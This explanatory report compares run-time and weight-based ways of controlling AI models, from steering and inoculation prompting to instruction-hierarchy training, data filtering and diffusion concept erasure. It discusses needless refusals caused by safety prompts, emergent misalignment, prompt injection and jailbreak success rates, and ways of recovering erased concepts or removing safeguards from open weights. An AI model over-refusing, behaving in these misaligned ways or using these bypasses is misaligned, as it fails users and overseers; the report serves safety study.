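The better method seems to depend on the model. AlphaEdit did much worse than MEMIT in Anand's test on Qwen, but *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that it clearly outperformed MEMIT in Llama 3. Both failed after 2,000 edits. Making all the edits in one batch preserved general ability better. *EngramEdit* (2026) avoids most of the damage by changing only vectors that represent selected short word sequences. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96 per cent of its average score on six general tasks.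 The danger therefore comes from repeatedly changing matrices that the model uses for everything, so a company whose catalogue changes every week would do better to put it in the context.

### Steering harder, writing worse

Steering at run time can also damage text, but the developer can adjust the strength of the steering for each request. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) measured this trade-off in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, using summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They steered 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 70 billion parameters, towards a topic, a sentiment, simpler language or toxicity. The steering vectors came from 100 pairs of texts, and the strength λ ranged from −5 to 5.

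In Llama 8B, summary quality was stable for sentiment steering between −1.5 and 1.5. Above a strength of about 2, quality fell substantially in all models. The summaries first included invented facts that suited the intended effect, such as good news that was not in the article. At higher strengths, they just repeated a few words. Toxicity was the hardest to steer towards, because the model's safety training counteracted the steering vector. Llama 8B hardly became toxic until a strength of 2, but quality had already started to fall at 1. Larger models tolerated stronger steering.

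The table compares steering with prompting in the smallest Llama model on news articles. The first two columns use prompts alone.

| Measure | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for the property | Steering, λ = 1 | Steering, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
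| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Prompting hardly affected text quality. It was a weaker form of control than steering mainly in small models. In larger ones, the two were about equally strong, although Braun and colleagues summarize prompting as the weaker form.

Combining steering with prompting made moderate steering much more effective. In Gemma 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a suitable prompt changed sentiment as much as a strength of 1.5 without one. The combination usually gave the best balance between control and quality, but at strengths above 1 it could damage the text more than steering alone. Braun and colleagues also tried switching the steering vector off at tokens where the activation already lay far enough in the intended direction. This reduced the damage but weakened the control. Their measurements were automatic, so they may have missed subtle invented facts.

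Steering can also leave the text fluent but change a closely related behaviour. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless requests, using versions of the methods designed to preserve refusals of harmful ones. With difference-of-means steering, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 92 per cent of the harmless requests, up from 84. Its safety score on plainly harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.93, but when the same requests came with a jailbreak, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.27. All five methods lowered the jailbreak score in all four models, so a test with only plain requests would have been misleading.

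### The cost of long instructions

A system prompt does not change the model's weights, but a long one adds computation to every request. If a customer asks a 50-token question under a 2,000-token prompt, nearly 98 per cent of the input is instructions. The server can reduce this computation by storing and reusing the keys and values for a fixed prompt.

Needless refusals are harder to attribute to length. The safety prompt in *A Systematic Study* more than doubled them in Llama-2-7B, but it also told the model to be careful. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) compared differently worded prompts that all asked models to judge whether text was offensive. Several older models refused more often when the wording didn't force them to answer, and the refusal rate of Llama-2-13B reached 74 per cent. The wording of an instruction can cause refusals, but neither experiment isolates the effect of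 the instruction's length.

### Supplying a trait during training

Run-time methods can also reduce the side effects of fine-tuning if the developer uses them during training. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced one such method, *persona vectors*, which represent traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. A program generates contrasting replies from a description of the trait and computes a difference-of-means vector from them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two ways to use this vector. A developer can subtract it at run time, after training has strengthened the trait, or *add* it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which is called preventative steering.

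Adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning can keep the model from learning that trait. Suppose the model's activations lie at position 1 along the vector, and the training examples would be most probable at position 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to make up the difference of 2. If the program adds 2 during training, the activations are already at 3, and the weights don't have to change in that direction. When the program stops adding the vector, the activations return to 1. If it adds 3 during training instead, training changes the weights to compensate by −1, and the finished model ends up at 0, with less of the trait than before.

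Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared both uses when teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 new facts. Learning unfamiliar facts can make a model more willing to invent others, because both involve stating things its earlier training didn't support. Chen and Arditi chose the strength of each method so that hallucination returned to its original level.

| Model | Questions about the new facts answered correctly (%) |
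|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 93 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, vector subtracted at run time | 37 |
| Vector added during fine-tuning, then removed | 79 |

Subtracting the vector at run time also substantially lowered the MMLU score, whereas preventative steering did not. This is probably because training can adjust the rest of the network to an added vector, while a finished network has not been adjusted to a subtracted one. When Chen and Arditi used preventative steering with harmless medical data, sycophancy and hallucination fell below their original levels, to about zero, which is consistent with the example with position 0.

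Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results from an independent test in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that strongly encouraged sycophancy or hallucination. Preventative steering again had little effect on MMLU scores, but it only partly suppressed the traits. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hallucination score was still 94.6 per cent at the highest steering strength. Tang and colleagues added the vector at one layer, while Chen and Arditi added it at every layer, which may explain much of the difference.

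The vectors also affected refusals. With the hallucination vector, the success rate of harmful requests in one safety test fell from 61 to 22 per cent in Llama 3.1 and from 72 to 4 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. This mostly reversed earlier damage, because fine-tuning on hallucinations seems to have weakened refusals. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects and made Llama slightly less safe, raising the rate from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run. The experiment also can't show which use of the vectors is better, because Tang and colleagues tested run-time subtraction on the original models, not the fine-tuned ones.

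### Asking for a trait during training

*Inoculation prompting* applies the same idea with words. The developer fine-tunes the model on data with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it then did both even in unrelated conversations. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model learned to use capitals but still replied in English. The separation wasn't perfect, since the model used capitals less consistently than when it was trained without the instruction.

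One likely reason is that fine-tuning steps are smaller for tokens to which the model already gives a high probability. Each step includes the factor 1 − P, where P is that probability. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, the factor falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so training pushes the model much less towards speaking Spanish everywhere.

The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the prompt. The model still learned to write insecure code but answered other questions almost normally. Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20 to 3 per cent. The instruction has to describe the trait. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar one that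 didn't mention them failed.

However, other prompts may still bring out the trait. Tan and colleagues still got broad misbehaviour with the system prompt "You write insecure code". Dubiński and colleagues found that even "You are a direct, honest assistant" could bring it out in models trained with the evil instruction, but not in the original GPT-4.1.

The most extreme example from Dubiński and colleagues uses 90 answers based on Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. A model trained on this mix without inoculation called itself Hitler in 31 per cent of replies when asked its name in a special format from the training data. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation failed in one. Without a system prompt, four of the other nine never called themselves Hitler, and three did so in at most 1 per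 cent of replies. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent. The rate was also substantial with the *opposite* instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Another inoculation prompt worked much better, so results from one wording may not apply to another.

Training a model on its own replies reduces the problem. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers. Under the inoculation prompt, it then gave misaligned answers to 21.6 per cent of other questions if another model had written the training replies, and to 11.6 per cent if it had written them itself. Training on its own replies also stopped prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt from triggering any misalignment. Including written reasoning in the training data helped too, but neither measure eliminated the problem.

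If the coffee company's support chats were accurate but full of flattery, it might use inoculation, adding "You flatter customers" to the training examples and removing the sentence after training. It would then have to test the assistant with its real system prompt, because even an instruction like "Be friendly to customers" might bring the flattery back.

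## Which holds against hostile users and changes of ownership?

A hostile user deliberately looks for a way around a rule, while a new owner may be able to delete the rule. Their options depend on which parts of the deployed system they control.

| Party | What it controls | What it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| User | Their own messages and any text they paste in | Nothing, though they can try to talk the model out of a rule |
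| Application developer | The system prompt, examples, retrieved documents and its own checks on replies | Any of these |
| Host, which runs the model | Activations, logits, sampling settings, filters and its own standing instructions | Any of these, and the application developer's prompt |
| Whoever holds the weights | All of the above and the weights themselves | Every run-time intervention at once, and any LoRA stored separately; trained behaviour only by changing the weights again |

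One company can appear in several rows. A host needs a copy of the weights to run the model, so often only a contract keeps it out of the last row. If the coffee company rents its model, it is an application developer. Whoever buys the company can delete the line about rivals' products but can't change the host's filters. If the buyer moves the assistant to another host, the assistant can keep that line but loses the old host's filters, steering vectors and logit rules.

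The table leaves out people who write text that a model later reads. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that someone who manipulates public data can influence models that developers train on it. Someone who writes a web page can try to do the same at run time, whenever an assistant fetches the page.

### Why prompts are exposed

The network receives the system prompt, the user's message and a fetched page as one sequence of tokens, and the attention formula gives no priority to the developer's. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, special tokens separate the messages and labels identify who wrote each one (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025), but these markers are also tokens. A database can reject a command from an unauthorized user whatever the command says, whereas a language model processes everything and has only learned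 to treat some of it differently.

The host also cannot reliably separate instructions from information in advance. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) notes that a message is not inherently an instruction or data. Suppose the coffee company receives an email that says "Please list three alternatives to your M7 grinder". The sentence is just text to summarize if an employee asks the assistant for a summary of the email, but if the employee asks it to deal with the email, the sentence becomes a request that conflicts with the rule about rivals.

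Engineers speak of *prompt injection* when text from an outside source makes a model act against the instructions it should follow. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) explains that both prompt injection and jailbreaks can be analysed as failures of priority. The model is able to follow the developer's rule, but it follows a conflicting instruction from a less trusted source instead. (This also happens with honest users, as the tests by Geng and colleagues showed.)

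### Training a model to rank its instructions

Writing the order of priority into the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the added sentence is more text in the same channel. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evidence that this helps little when instructions conflict, and infers from earlier work that a model is unlikely to rank instructions robustly without additional training.

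Developers therefore train models on conflicts. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, tool. Here the "system" message comes from the host, the coffee company's instructions would go into the "developer" message, and "tool" covers whatever a search or another program returns. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally:

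B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if at least one reply belongs to both sets, and B_i = B_{i−1} otherwise

B_0 is the set of all possible replies, and C_i is the set of replies that satisfy the i-th source, with sources ordered from most to least trusted. Suppose the company forbids recommending rivals, and a customer asks for an answer under 50 words that recommends a rival's grinder. The company's rule removes every reply that recommends a rival. Some of the remaining replies are under 50 words, so the customer's limit narrows the set further. None of them recommends a rival's grinder, so the model should ignore that request. Taken literally, the formula would discard all of the customer's instructions if one conflicted, so it makes more sense to apply it to one instruction at a time.

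Guo and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini on a set of tasks built around this rule. Each task has a trusted instruction that is easy to follow, such as including a certain word, and a short program that checks whether the reply obeys it. One of the tasks is to avoid competitors, which is very close to the coffee company's rule. Another language model writes a message that conflicts with the trusted instruction and adapts it during training. GPT-5-Mini earns a reward if its reply passes the check.

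The instructions are easy because when a model fails a hard task, nobody can tell whether it ranked the instructions wrongly or couldn't do the task. The program judges the answers instead of a language model, which would make mistakes that the model in training could learn to exploit. A model could also earn rewards by refusing anything that looks suspicious, so some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model's average helpfulness score on safety tests was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

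| Measure | GPT-5-Mini (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted instruction obeyed, average of 16 tests | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Developer obeyed over user, internal conversations | 83 | 95 |
| System message obeyed over developer, internal conversations | 86 | 86 |
| Prompt injections resisted, internal test | 44 | 100 |
| Unsafe behaviour, given a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6 | 0.7 |
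| Tasks on which human testers broke the rule | 36.2 | 11.7 |
| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's older o1 | 71 | 66 |

The human testers provide the best evidence about hostile users, because they could revise their messages after each failure and earned a bonus for success. The 127 testers averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original. Only about 0.4 per cent of single attempts worked. A test that tries each message once would therefore make the model look much safer than it is against someone who keeps trying.

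OpenAI tested its own model, partly with conversations that outsiders can't inspect. The human testers also worked on the same kinds of tasks as the training, which probably inflated the result. The gains on tests from other sources are better evidence that the model learned something general. The gain also isn't limited to OpenAI's model. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) reports improvements of about 20 percentage points on conflicting instructions across several model families, much better than the modest improvements Geng and colleagues got from fine-tuning.

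After such training, the rule is still written in the prompt, but the model's weights determine how reliably it overrides the user's wishes. The same system prompt can therefore work better on one model than on another. OpenAI compared the gpt-oss models with its closed model o4-mini on a test where the system message forbade a phrase and the user tried to make the model say it. o4-mini resisted in 91.7 per cent of cases, the larger gpt-oss model in 78.0 and the smaller one in 63.9. OpenAI warns that a system message may give developers less protection against jailbreaks on the gpt-oss models. If the coffee company moved its assistant to one of them to save money, it would have to test its prompt again, even if the wording stayed the same.

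### What travels with released weights

Run-time layers consist of text sent to the model or software that surrounds it, so a file of weights doesn't include them. For this reason, OpenAI called its document on gpt-oss a model card instead of a system card. In it, OpenAI tells developers that they may need to add safeguards to match those in its own services. Similarly, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Z.ai can protect the service it hosts, but that protection is lost when somebody runs the weights on their own hardware.

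*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can publish a filter with the weights, but users can trivially disable it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends such filters against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as ready-made parts for companies that want to build a safe product. A developer can include a constant steering vector in the release by storing it as a bias, but it is then a weight change.

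Safeguards trained into a model are copied along with its weights, but further training can weaken them, even when no one intends it. The developer can't fix this in copies that other people hold, and people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

### Leaving knowledge out from the start

The effects of filtering the pretraining data may last longer, because a later owner has to teach the model what it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on knowledge related to biological threats, using questions that experts had designed as a relatively harmless stand-in for the dangerous material.

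The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data. For the most strictly filtered model, a program removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which came to 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of the midtraining documents. For another version, a small classifier kept harmless documents in the midtraining data, so only 5 per cent of the midtraining documents were removed. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

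A model that knows no biology can score 46 per cent on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also had the models rate each answer separately, and in that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not appear to decline.

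The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards in the comparison. Further training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.06 per cent of the models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is a small amount, and that someone who can do a little further training could usually do more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material, since the stand-in dataset and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were also small and had no instruction tuning, so the result may not carry over to the leading models.

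Other experiments give mixed evidence on how long filtering lasts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as the unwanted subject and removed single tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing computation by a factor of only about 30. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, and filtering was about ten times as resistant to further training as a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

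In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found filtering alone much less durable. Their filtered model with a billion parameters needed training on only 0.10 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. They then added a step after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, using some of the removed documents and adjusting the model in the opposite direction, to make it worse at predicting them. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many, but it did somewhat worse on questions about biology, the subject closest to medicine.

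The figures of 0.10 million and 300 million tokens are not comparable. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, which depends partly on style and common vocabulary that a model can probably learn quickly. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specialized facts. Still, the contrast shows that a claim that a model "resists further training" means little unless it states the test and the threshold used.

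Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for general dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues discuss experiments in which filtering out toxic text did not make models reliably more robust. Their explanation is that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no precise facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. If this is right, removing reviews of rival grinders might keep the coffee company's assistant from learning their prices, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from recommending the grinders.

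Even for knowledge, whether filtering works depends on how it is done. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, for which OpenAI had reused a filter from GPT-4o. They can't say why it failed, because model cards usually don't report how much data a filter removed.

### Why one layer isn't enough

Filtering has a more basic weakness. It removes certain facts from a model but not the ability to read, so the model can still use those facts when they are supplied at run time. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the context. An assistant with a search tool may therefore find what its developer took out.

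A post-training method called circuit breaking covered this gap. It trains LoRA matrices that scramble the activations for an unwanted subject and leave other activations mostly unchanged. Models with this safeguard answered badly even when given the abstract. Filtering held up better against further training, and circuit breaking held up better against supplied documents, so using both protected against more than either did alone. But no combination withstood further training and supplied documents used together.

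The table of who controls what supports combining intervention points. A rule in the prompt is useful against a customer but not against a new owner, who can delete it. Filtering the training data still offers some protection after the weights change hands, but a user can get around it by pasting in a document containing the missing knowledge. If the weights are closed, the host can watch for such documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the host could also give trusted users access to a database of that knowledge and keep it from everyone else. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another way to serve both groups, in which the developer confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the weights during training and removes that part from the public version.

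Filtering appears to be compatible with refusal training. Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models are harder to train to refuse, since they may not recognize what they are supposed to refuse. Their models learned to refuse medical questions better after token filtering than without it.

More layers aren't always better, though. Guo and colleagues tried several run-time additions, such as repeating the trusted instruction after the user's message or having a second model rewrite the reply. Some of these helped the original GPT-5-Mini, but after the priority training they added little protection, reduced general ability more and sometimes made the model less robust. A monitor that checked each finished reply did help, cutting human testers' success rate from 11.7 to 7.1 per cent. The monitor was a second copy of the same model, so it may have missed some of the same attacks, and a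 different model might have caught more.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can rely only on safeguards built into them, so it has to find out before release what others could turn the model into. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss by training more dangerous versions of the larger model, and concluded that even these stayed below its threshold for "High" capability in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute considers audits with full access to the weights and careful selection of training data to be two of the most important measures for open models. For high-risk systems, it also lists withholding the weights as an option.

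## How does the comparison come out for image generators?

Many image generators, including the open-weight Stable Diffusion, are *diffusion models*. They start with random noise and remove a little of it at a time, often in 30 to 50 steps, until a picture remains. A developer can intervene while these steps run or change the model's weights. The two options are unusually easy to compare because the best-known methods of each kind use almost the same formula.

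### From noise to a picture

During training, a program takes a picture x_0, adds random noise ε and has the network predict the noise from the result. The loss is the squared difference between the real and the predicted noise, as Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, explain. The noisy picture is

x_t = √α · x_0 + √(1 − α) · ε

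where α is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is almost nothing else. Given a prediction of ε, the program can solve for the clean picture:

x_0 ≈ (x_t − √(1 − α) · ε) / √α

Suppose √α is 0.8, √(1 − α) is 0.6 and one number in the noisy picture is 0.78. If the network predicts noise of 0.2, the clean value should be about 0.83, and if it predicts 0.5, the clean value should be 0.6. Early estimates are poor, so the program moves only part of the way towards them and then runs the network again.

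The network also receives the user's prompt. In older versions of Stable Diffusion, the prompt enters through cross-attention layers, in which each part of the picture attends to the prompt's tokens.

### Pushing towards the text and away from it

Simply giving the network the text tends to produce pictures that match it only loosely. Developers strengthen its effect with *classifier-free guidance*. At each step, the network makes one prediction without the text, ε_u, and one with it, ε_c. The program then uses

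ε = ε_u + w(ε_c − ε_u)

If ε_u is 0.2, ε_c is 0.5 and w is 7.5, the result is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. With w = 1 the result is 0.5, the ordinary prediction with the text, and with w = 0 the text has no effect. A scale of 7.5 is a common test setting for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) uses it too. As in proxy tuning, the program subtracts one prediction from another to isolate an effect, then adds it back at a chosen strength.

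A *negative prompt* names something that should not appear. If the coffee company generates advertisements, it might enter "a rival's logo". The usual method puts the prediction for this text, ε_n, in the place of ε_u:

ε = ε_n + w(ε_c − ε_n)

If ε_n is 0.6, the result is 0.6 + 7.5 × (−0.1) = −0.15. The user's text alone would have raised the prediction above 0.2, but the negative prompt lowers it below that. A large w can therefore turn a small difference between the predictions for wanted and unwanted content into a large change in the final prediction.

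Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), introduced in 2023, keeps ε_u and adds a third prediction, ε_s, for a built-in description of unsafe content. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) describes it as reversing unsafe guidance during denoising. In simplified form,

ε = ε_u + w[(ε_c − ε_u) − μ(ε_s − ε_u)]

With ε_s = 0.6 and μ = 0.5, this gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95 instead of 2.45. SLD sets μ to zero wherever the user's text doesn't seem to lead towards unsafe content, so images for harmless requests should change little. But the network makes three predictions per step instead of two.

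### Storing the push in the weights

*Concept erasure* changes a model so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as an artist's style or nudity. Gandikota and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), in 2023. It fine-tunes the network so that, when the prompt names the concept, the prediction becomes

ε_u − η(ε_c − ε_u)

Both predictions in this formula come from a frozen copy of the original model. With the same numbers and η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

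If training reaches this target and leaves ε_u at 0.2, ordinary guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05. The original model gives the same result with a guidance scale of −7.5. For this prompt, ESD therefore stores negative guidance in the weights, and raising w to make the concept appear pushes the image further from it. For other prompts the two results no longer match, because the training changes weights that the network uses for every prompt.

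Many later methods reuse ESD's loss, according to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026). Among the others, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training and calculates new cross-attention matrices with a formula, much as MEMIT does for facts. Gradient ascent trains the network to get worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept.

### Training towards a reward

*Reward fine-tuning* trains a diffusion model to produce images that score well, for instance on a model that predicts how attractive people will find them. As with language models, the ideal result under a KL penalty is the original distribution reweighted towards high rewards. With a suitable reward, this amounts to conditioning the original model on a description. Uehara and colleagues therefore group reward fine-tuning with classifier guidance, an older run-time method that uses a separate classifier to steer each step of generation.

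The KL penalty is harder to apply to pictures than to text. A diffusion model can reach the same picture through countless sequences of noisy pictures, and no program can add up all their probabilities to get the probability of the picture. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers often drop the penalty, which makes large-scale training unstable, or penalize changes along the whole denoising path, which has given weaker results.

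Fine-tuning the model on pictures that a program has selected by rejection sampling avoids the need to calculate the KL divergence, because these pictures already follow the ideal distribution. Pictures selected by simpler rules also follow an ideal distribution, but for a modified reward. For example, if the program draws two pictures and keeps the better one, a picture that beats 90 per cent of the others becomes 1.8 times as likely as before, and one that beats only 10 per cent becomes 0.2 times as likely.

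Anil and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning only the early denoising steps and using the original weights for the rest. Very noisy pictures are easier to model, but the final reward is harder to predict from them. With Stable Diffusion 2, the method raised a score for how well pictures match their prompts by about 9 per cent over the original model.

### Run-time and weight-based methods on the same tests

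Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, compared SLD with six weight-based methods, including ESD. The table below shows some of the results from their supplement, which covers three kinds of unsafe content. To measure damage to related concepts, they took the 100 dictionary words closest to each erased concept and checked whether the model could still draw them. The last column gives results for prompts that a search had optimized to bring the unsafe content back.

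| Method | Unsafe pictures (%) | Related concepts still drawn (%) | Unsafe pictures under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.7 | 58.9 | 80.1 |
| SLD (run time) | 34.0 | 52.7 | 49.6 |
| ESD | 34.4 | 12.7 | 47.9 |
| UCE | 60.4 | 55.0 | 77.6 |
| MACE | 34.2 | 12.6 | 35.8 |
| RECELER | 27.1 | 30.6 | 36.5 |

SLD and ESD suppressed unsafe content equally well and were about equally resistant to attack, but SLD kept most related concepts, while ESD lost nearly four fifths of them. Both rely on negative guidance, so the difference is probably that SLD can switch off when a prompt looks harmless, whereas ESD's changed weights affect every prompt. The weight-based methods MACE and RECELER resisted attack better, but they also lost many related concepts.

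*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested for a different side effect: whether removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 made it worse at following harmless prompts, such as "a green banana and a brown dog". The study compared one run-time method, SAFREE, with 15 weight-based methods. SAFREE weakens the parts of the prompt's representation that it associates with unwanted content. The composition score below averages eight tests of colours, shapes, positions, numbers and similar details. The last column is the FID, a standard measure of image quality for which lower is better.

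| Method | Nudity removed (%) | Composition score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0.321 | 17.9 |
| SAFREE (run time) | 93.0 | 0.296 | 18.2 |
| UCE | 93.5 | 0.324 | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93.0 | 0.287 | 18.0 |
| ResAlign, version that favours quality | 100 | 0.312 | 18.5 |
| ADV | 100 | 0.203 | 18.5 |
| EraseDiff | 100 | 0.052 | 73.1 |

The run-time method ranks in the middle. Komaei Koma and colleagues emphasize a trade-off between thorough erasure and composition. Several methods show it, but ResAlign removed all the nudity and lost only 3 per cent of its composition score. FID can miss a loss of composition, as it did with ADV, whose FID hardly changed although it lost more than a third of its ability to compose a scene. Its pictures may therefore look fine but show the wrong things.

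UCE's results depend heavily on the test. It removed nearly all the nudity in Komaei Koma and colleagues' test, which used 200 prompts about nudity, but hardly any unsafe content in Moon and colleagues' benchmark, which used about 10,000 varied prompts for each kind of unsafe content.

A third comparison is less conclusive than its ranking suggests. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) built *eval-unlearn*, software that runs seven weight-based and five run-time methods through the same tests. On the accompanying *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard*, two weight-based methods came first and second in removing nudity while preserving quality, and SLD came third. The other run-time methods were sixth, seventh, eleventh and twelfth. The last two produced no nudity in any test, but their pictures matched the prompts poorly. However, every score in one of the attack tests is close to a multiple of one twelfth,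 which suggests that the test used only about a dozen prompts. Mansi and colleagues also note that SLD runs on a version of the model with its own safety fine-tuning, so its score isn't purely a run-time result.

Weight-based methods should be faster to use, since run-time methods add computation to every request, as *TEA* (2026) points out. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark of five weight-based methods, seems to contradict this, reporting that the time per picture rose from about 2.5 seconds to as much as 19.8 seconds. The increase is hard to explain for UCE, which only replaces numbers in existing matrices. UCE's times ranged from 5.1 to 19.8 seconds depending on the kind of concept, so differences in software or settings are a more likely cause than the method.

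Nearly all these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. *Haste Makes Waste?* notes that most erasure methods were designed for such models and that newer architectures need extra care.

### Removed or only avoided?

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to erase a concept. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the model no longer generates the concept when a prompt names it, but could still do so by another route. In *destruction-based removal*, training makes pictures of the concept improbable, whatever the prompt. ESD's formula suggests avoidance, because it changes the prediction for the concept's name and is not meant to change ε_u. Gradient ascent is closer to removal.

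To tell the two apart, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues erased ten kinds of object and three artistic styles with seven weight-based methods. Given ordinary prompts, all the edited models produced the concept in fewer than 5 per cent of pictures. The researchers then tried to recover it in several ways:

- **A trained input.** They optimized an input vector until the model produced the concept. This is the image counterpart of a soft prompt.
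- **A head start.** The original model carried out the first few of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model finished the picture.
- **Extra noise.** They added noise after each step, which lets the model explore pictures it would otherwise pass by.

With the trained input, the concept came back in more than half the pictures for three methods, including UCE and the version of ESD that changes only cross-attention, and in about a third for the version that fine-tunes the other layers instead. Gradient ascent and two other methods kept the rate below a tenth, but they also damaged more of what the model was supposed to keep. Their models drew unrelated concepts correctly only 52 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 75 per cent for the other four.

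None of these tests is conclusive alone. A trained input learns from pictures of the concept, so it may supply some of the missing information itself. A head start may do the same, because a partly denoised picture may already contain the outline of a church. The tests can also give different results for the same method. STEREO, one of the most resistant methods, withstood the trained input but produced the concept in about a fifth of pictures when the original model did the first ten steps. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues therefore treat avoidance and removal as tendencies, with some methods in between.

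In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used activation steering instead. They recorded how the original model's activations responded to a concept and added the main features of that response to the edited model's activations. This often restored objects and nudity but had little effect on most artistic styles and copyrighted characters. Adding random features of the same strength rarely restored anything. Here too, part of the concept may have come from the added features, and some pictures contained only a typical texture or a part of the object.

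Such tests require access to the inside of the model. Users of a hosted service can usually only type text, but they may be able to get a picture of a removed object by describing it without naming it. Wei and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail" for a dog. When prompts named the object, MACE reduced the share of pictures containing it from 94 to 1 per cent. With long descriptions, the share fell only from 77 to 30 per cent. The test shows little about celebrities, because even the original model seldom drew the right person from a description.

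Erasure also affected neighbouring concepts. After MACE erased an object, the model still drew random other objects 92 per cent of the time but similar ones only 79 per cent, compared with about 94 per cent for both in the original model. Erasing bicycles, for example, made the model worse at drawing motorbikes. Wei and colleagues found that erasure mostly preserved image quality. They also report that ESD increased both gender and ethnic bias, but on their main measure gender bias rose while ethnic bias stayed the same or fell.

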